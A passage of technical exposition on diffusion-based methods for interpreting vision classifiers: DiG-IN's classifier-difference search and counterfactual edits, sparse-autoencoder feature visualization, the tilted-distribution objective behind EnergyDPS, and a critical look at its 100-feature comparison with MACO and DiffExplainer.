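DiG-IN searches for the starting noise and the prompt's numbers together. With DDIM, the finished image is a fixed function of the noise $z_T$, the encoded prompt $C_t$ at each step, and a second code $\varnothing_t$ at each step. This second code represents an empty prompt. The model compares its noise estimates with and without the real prompt and exaggerates the difference, so that the image follows the prompt more closely. The search solves

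$$\max_{z_T,\,(C_t),\,(\varnothing_t)}\; -L\big(\mathcal{D}(z_0)\big)$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the decoder and $L$ is any loss that can be computed from the image. The gradient has to pass back through every denoising step. Storing all the intermediate results would take too much memory, so the method recomputes them when needed.

One of the losses compares two classifiers, $f$ and $g$. The search starts from "a photograph of a" followed by a class name and maximizes $p_f(y\mid x) - p_g(y\mid x)$, so it looks for images that $f$ assigns to class $y$ and $g$ does not. This fits the earlier advice to keep the generator fixed and change the classifier. A detail that raises both probabilities by the same amount leaves the difference unchanged, however natural the generator makes it look, so the objective does not favor adding it, though it can still remain from the starting image.

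Augustin and colleagues first compared an adversarially trained vision transformer with an ordinary one. The images that only the robust network recognized kept the object's shape but had smooth, cartoon-like surfaces, which agrees with earlier evidence that robust networks rely more on shape.

They then compared an ordinary ImageNet classifier with CLIP, which classified each image by matching it to the class names. Only CLIP labeled a plain waffle "waffle iron", a stone bridge "steel arch bridge", and a spoon on a wooden table "wooden spoon". It also classified an image of the words "space bar" against outer space as a space bar. CLIP seems to respond to parts of the class name separately. The researchers searched a large collection of web images for similar scenes and found that CLIP made the same mistakes on them. It also labeled 14 percent of ImageNet's test photographs of viaducts "steel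 arch bridge". The errors found with the synthetic images are therefore not artifacts of Stable Diffusion.

### Counterfactuals and edited backgrounds

The same framework can edit a real photograph so that its class changes. Augustin and colleagues first find the noise and codes that reproduce the photograph. They then replace the class name in its caption, for example "dog" with "cat", and optimize

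$$\log p_f(y\mid x) - d(x,\hat x)$$

where $\hat x$ is the original photograph and $d$ penalizes changes outside the main object. A separate segmentation network outlines the object.

In a user study, participants compared these images with those from an earlier diffusion method, published in 2022, that needs an adversarially trained classifier. They rated 76 percent of the new images and 40 percent of the old ones as realistic. They preferred the new image in 59.5 percent of cases and the old one in 18.1 percent. These ratings measure realism and the presence of the target class's features, but changing the word in the caption makes Stable Diffusion draw a cat before the classifier plays any part. The researchers note that the classifier often gives the result of this first step a low probability, and it is the later changes that reveal something about the classifier.

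Reversing the penalty keeps the object and lets the background change, which directly addresses the problem of the lawn behind the mower. One unit in a ResNet-50 was suspected of linking fiddler crabs with sand. In edits to a real photograph of a crab, raising the unit's activation made the sand more prominent, and lowering it made the sand disappear. The crab hardly changed, but the classifier's confidence in "fiddler crab" changed greatly. In another case, altering only the surface of the water around a fireboat and around an alligator led the classifier to label both pictures "great white shark", although neither contained any part of a shark.

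This is much stronger evidence than a picture of a crab on sand would be. Stable Diffusion supplied the appearance of the sand, but adding or removing it changes the classifier's output. As with other counterfactuals, though, something else may have changed along with the sand.

DiG-IN can also make archetypes of internal units without starting from a photograph. For four units that all responded to water, it produced images of four different kinds of water, and the images for one unit did not strongly activate the others. A vision-language model identifies an object in the training photographs that most activate the unit, and the starting prompt names that object. The search therefore starts close to those photographs and may miss responses that they do not show.

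### Sparse autoencoder features

Zhou and colleagues used guidance at every step to visualize features found by a sparse autoencoder. A layer can represent many more patterns than it has neurons if each pattern is a direction that several neurons share. This is called superposition, and it would explain why single neurons often respond to unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the directions. If $v$ is the list of activations at one position in the layer, it computes

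$$h = W_E v + b_E, \qquad f = \text{Top-}k(h), \qquad \hat v = W_D f + b_D$$

where Top-$k$ keeps the $k$ largest numbers and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts the weights so that $\hat v$ is as close as possible to the target activations, which in an ordinary autoencoder are $v$ itself. Each number in $f$ is the value of one feature, and it can serve as a unit like any other.

Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations of (1.2, 1.6), and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The dot products of the activations with these directions are 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. Keeping only the largest gives 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8), which reproduces the activations exactly, so a single direction describes a pattern that neither neuron represents alone.

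Zhou and colleagues trained a variant of this method on one layer of DINOv3, a network that learned from images without labels. The layer has 768 channels, and each position can use at most 64 features. In a small test, GPT-5.4 rated sets of four generated images from 1 to 4 on how clearly they shared a subject. The sets for features averaged 2.90, and those for single neurons averaged 2.24.

### The least change that reaches a given activation

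Instead of one extreme image, Zhou and colleagues look for a whole distribution of images, $q$, that activates the feature at some chosen average level $m$ and otherwise stays as close as possible to the distribution of natural images, $p$. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise:

$$\min_q\; \mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,p) = \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_q[s(x)]\ge m$$

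The solution is the tilted distribution

$$q_\beta(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{\beta s(x)}\big]$$

It multiplies the probability of each natural image by a factor that grows with the activation. To see why this is the solution, note that $\log(q_\beta/p) = \beta s - \log Z$. For any distribution $q$, it follows that

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,p) = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,q_\beta) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_q[s] - \log Z$$

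The first term on the right is never negative, and the second is at least $\beta m$ if $q$ reaches the average $m$. The divergence of any such $q$ is therefore at least $\beta m - \log Z$, and that of $q_\beta$ equals this bound when $\beta$ is chosen so that its own average is $m$. If $s$ is the log-probability of a class and $\beta = 1$, the result is the $p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$ of the Plug & Play work.

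Suppose that 90 percent of natural images have an activation of 0, 9 percent have 1, and 1 percent have 2. With $\beta = \ln 11$, the tilt multiplies these shares by 1, 11 and 121, which gives 0.90, 0.99 and 1.21. Dividing by their sum gives 29, 32 and 39 percent, with an average activation of 1.1. Discarding every image with an activation of 0 gives the same average, since 90 percent of the remaining images have an activation of 1 and 10 percent have 2. The divergence from natural images is 1.51 for the tilt and 2.30 for the cutoff.

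Zhou and colleagues object that a cutoff mostly returns images that barely pass it, as in this example, and that changing the cutoff slightly can replace many of them. But 29 percent of the tilted distribution's images in the example do not activate the feature at all. Although the tilted distribution is the closest to natural images, it is not necessarily the clearest explanation.

### A maximum and a typical sample

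The single most probable image under a distribution can look very different from the images one would draw from it. Let $p$ be a standard Gaussian over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet input, and let the activation be $s(x) = w^\top x$ with weights of length 1. Completing the square gives

$$q_\beta(x) \propto e^{-\lVert x\rVert^2/2\,+\,\beta w^\top x} \propto e^{-\lVert x-\beta w\rVert^2/2}$$

so the tilt simply moves the center of the Gaussian to $\beta w$. With $\beta = 10$, the most probable image is $10w$, which has a length of 10. A typical sample adds random variation in every dimension and has a length of about $\sqrt{100+150{,}528}$, or 388. Both have an activation of about 10. Almost no images from the distribution are anywhere near as short as the most probable one.

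An optimizer that maximizes activation under a penalty finds the short image. Zhou and colleagues correctly conclude that one optimized picture can be a poor representative of the images that excite a unit. But in the same example, the optimized image has the advantage of showing what causes the activation, which is hard to see in a typical image with that activation. The short image is an exact copy of the weights. The sample looks like plain noise, because it has length 388 and the part that excites the unit has length only 10. One would have to average about 1,500 samples before the copy of the weights was as strong as the remaining noise.

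Methods that fix the norm of the image, such as the 2009 procedure and MACO, remove the difference in length, but that difference is only the most obvious symptom.

### Guidance at every step

To draw samples from the tilted distribution, Zhou and colleagues use a method they call EnergyDPS:

1. Start from pure noise $x_N$.
2. Use the diffusion model to estimate the clean image $\hat x_0$ from the current noisy image $x_i$.
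3. Take an ordinary denoising step, which combines $x_i$, $\hat x_0$ and a little new noise in fixed proportions, to get $x'_{i-1}$.
4. Run $\hat x_0$ through the network under study, backpropagate the feature's activation to $x_i$, and add the gradient: $x_{i-1} = x'_{i-1} + \zeta_i\,\beta\,\nabla_{x_i} s(\hat x_0)$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no noise remains.

Here $\zeta_i$ is a step size. The network under study receives the estimate $\hat x_0$ because its responses to an image full of noise would mean little. The method needs no prompt and no extra training, so researchers can apply it to thousands of features in turn.

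Zhou and colleagues prove that guidance can produce exact samples, but only with a different correction, the gradient of $\log \mathbb{E}[e^{\beta s(x_0)}\mid x_i]$. Computing this expectation is impractical because it averages over all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one. EnergyDPS instead uses the activation of a single estimate of the clean image. Suppose a noisy image is equally likely to come from a clean image with an activation of 0 or one with an activation of 2. With $\beta = 1$, the exact logarithm is 1.43. But the single estimate blends the two images and might not activate the feature, so there may be no gradient toward the second image. The implementation also switches guidance off whenever the activation exceeds a set limit. Because of the approximation and this cutoff, EnergyDPS's images are not guaranteed to follow the tilted distribution.

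Samples generated at different guidance strengths can show what activates a feature weakly, including details that are missing from an extreme image. For one feature, weakly activating samples showed green surfaces and lines like those of a tennis court, and only the most strongly activating samples consistently showed a tennis ball. Such samples may partly address the finding that people who see only extreme images cannot predict a unit's more ordinary responses, but the evidence is a single case with no test on people.

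### The comparison on 100 features

Zhou and colleagues compared EnergyDPS with MACO and DiffExplainer on 100 features chosen at random from those that can reach high activations. They tuned the methods to reach similar activations, close to those of the top four ImageNet photographs. QualiCLIP and NRQM are automatic measures of image quality. Raters saw four images at a time, all from one unnamed method. They described what the images had in common and scored how clear the shared content was from 1 to 4.

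| Method | Activation | QualiCLIP | NRQM | Four people | GPT-5.4 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.5 | 0.42 | 4.49 | 2.02 | 2.09 | 2.57 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.3 | 0.33 | 6.75 | 1.79 | 2.14 | 1.90 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.2 | 0.58 | 6.78 | 2.88 | 2.90 | 3.09 |

EnergyDPS came first on every measure, though its lead over DiffExplainer on NRQM was negligible. Raters also agreed slightly more on its descriptions. EnergyDPS took 96 seconds per image, compared with 48 for MACO and 217 for DiffExplainer.

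The human scores in the table are averages over all four people. The paper's main table gives 1.92, 1.95 and 2.92, which match the averages over only the first three. Scores varied widely among the four people. One gave EnergyDPS 2.90 and MACO 2.77, while another gave them 3.57 and 1.02. All four preferred EnergyDPS, but four people are too few to estimate how strongly others would prefer it.

It is also uncertain how well the comparison represents the rival methods. The paper's appendix describes its version of MACO as optimizing pixels directly for 1,000 steps and does not mention the fixed magnitudes that define the original. DiffExplainer used Stable Diffusion, while EnergyDPS used a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, which also supplied the training images for the features. Zhou and colleagues consider this a handicap for EnergyDPS because Stable Diffusion is the stronger generator,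 but a generator trained on the photographs that defined the features may be better at drawing them.

The raters did not see ordinary photographs, which had been more helpful than synthetic images in the earlier studies. They judged only how clear the common subject was, and no one tested whether the images helped them predict the feature's response to a new photograph. The comparison left out VITAL and DiG-IN. Because DINOv3 has no classes, the comparison also provides no direct evidence about class archetypes.

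### The limits of prompts, and of activation as evidence

Zhou and colleagues argue that a prompt is too narrow a channel for internal features, many of which have no name. They support this with the equation used to derive the tilt. Suppose $q$ is the distribution of images for some prompt, and it reaches the average $m$. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,p) \ge \mathrm{KL}(q_\beta\,\Vert\,p) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,q_\beta)$$

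The images for a prompt therefore diverge from natural images more than the tilted distribution does, and the difference is at least their divergence from the tilted distribution. In the earlier example, the cutoff's divergence was 2.30 and the tilt's was 1.51. The difference, 0.80 when computed from unrounded values, is exactly the divergence between the two.

The inequality is correct, but it holds for every method that does not sample the tilted distribution exactly, including EnergyDPS. It does not give the size of the gap for prompts, which has to be measured by experiment, and the evidence so far is limited. DiffExplainer's images often showed a different subject from the dataset examples. The researchers tried DEXTER on one feature and report that it reached an activation of only 1.4, where the other methods reached about 15. However, DEXTER is designed mainly for classes, which have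 names, and one feature is not enough to judge it by.

They also warn against adding a second objective. In one experiment, they guided the images by both a feature's activation and their CLIP match to a description of a great white shark. The activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7 while the CLIP score rose from 4 to 41, and the content of the images changed completely. They call this drift, because the images come to show the added objective instead of the feature.

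If very different pictures can have nearly the same activation, as in this experiment, then reaching the right activation does not show that a picture's subject belongs to the feature. The natural image distribution enters the formula in the same way as the CLIP score, since the logarithm of the tilted distribution is $\log p(x) + \beta s(x)$ plus a constant. A diffusion model's tendency to generate certain subjects could therefore determine the content of a picture, just as the description of the shark did.

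Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the images depend on the diffusion model and that a natural-image prior can miss unnatural patterns that the network responds to. They repeated the test on 100 features with a diffusion model trained only on 70,000 photographs of faces, although few of the features can have had anything to do with faces. NRQM hardly changed, and QualiCLIP fell from 0.58 to 0.48, still above the 0.42 scored by MACO, which uses no generator.
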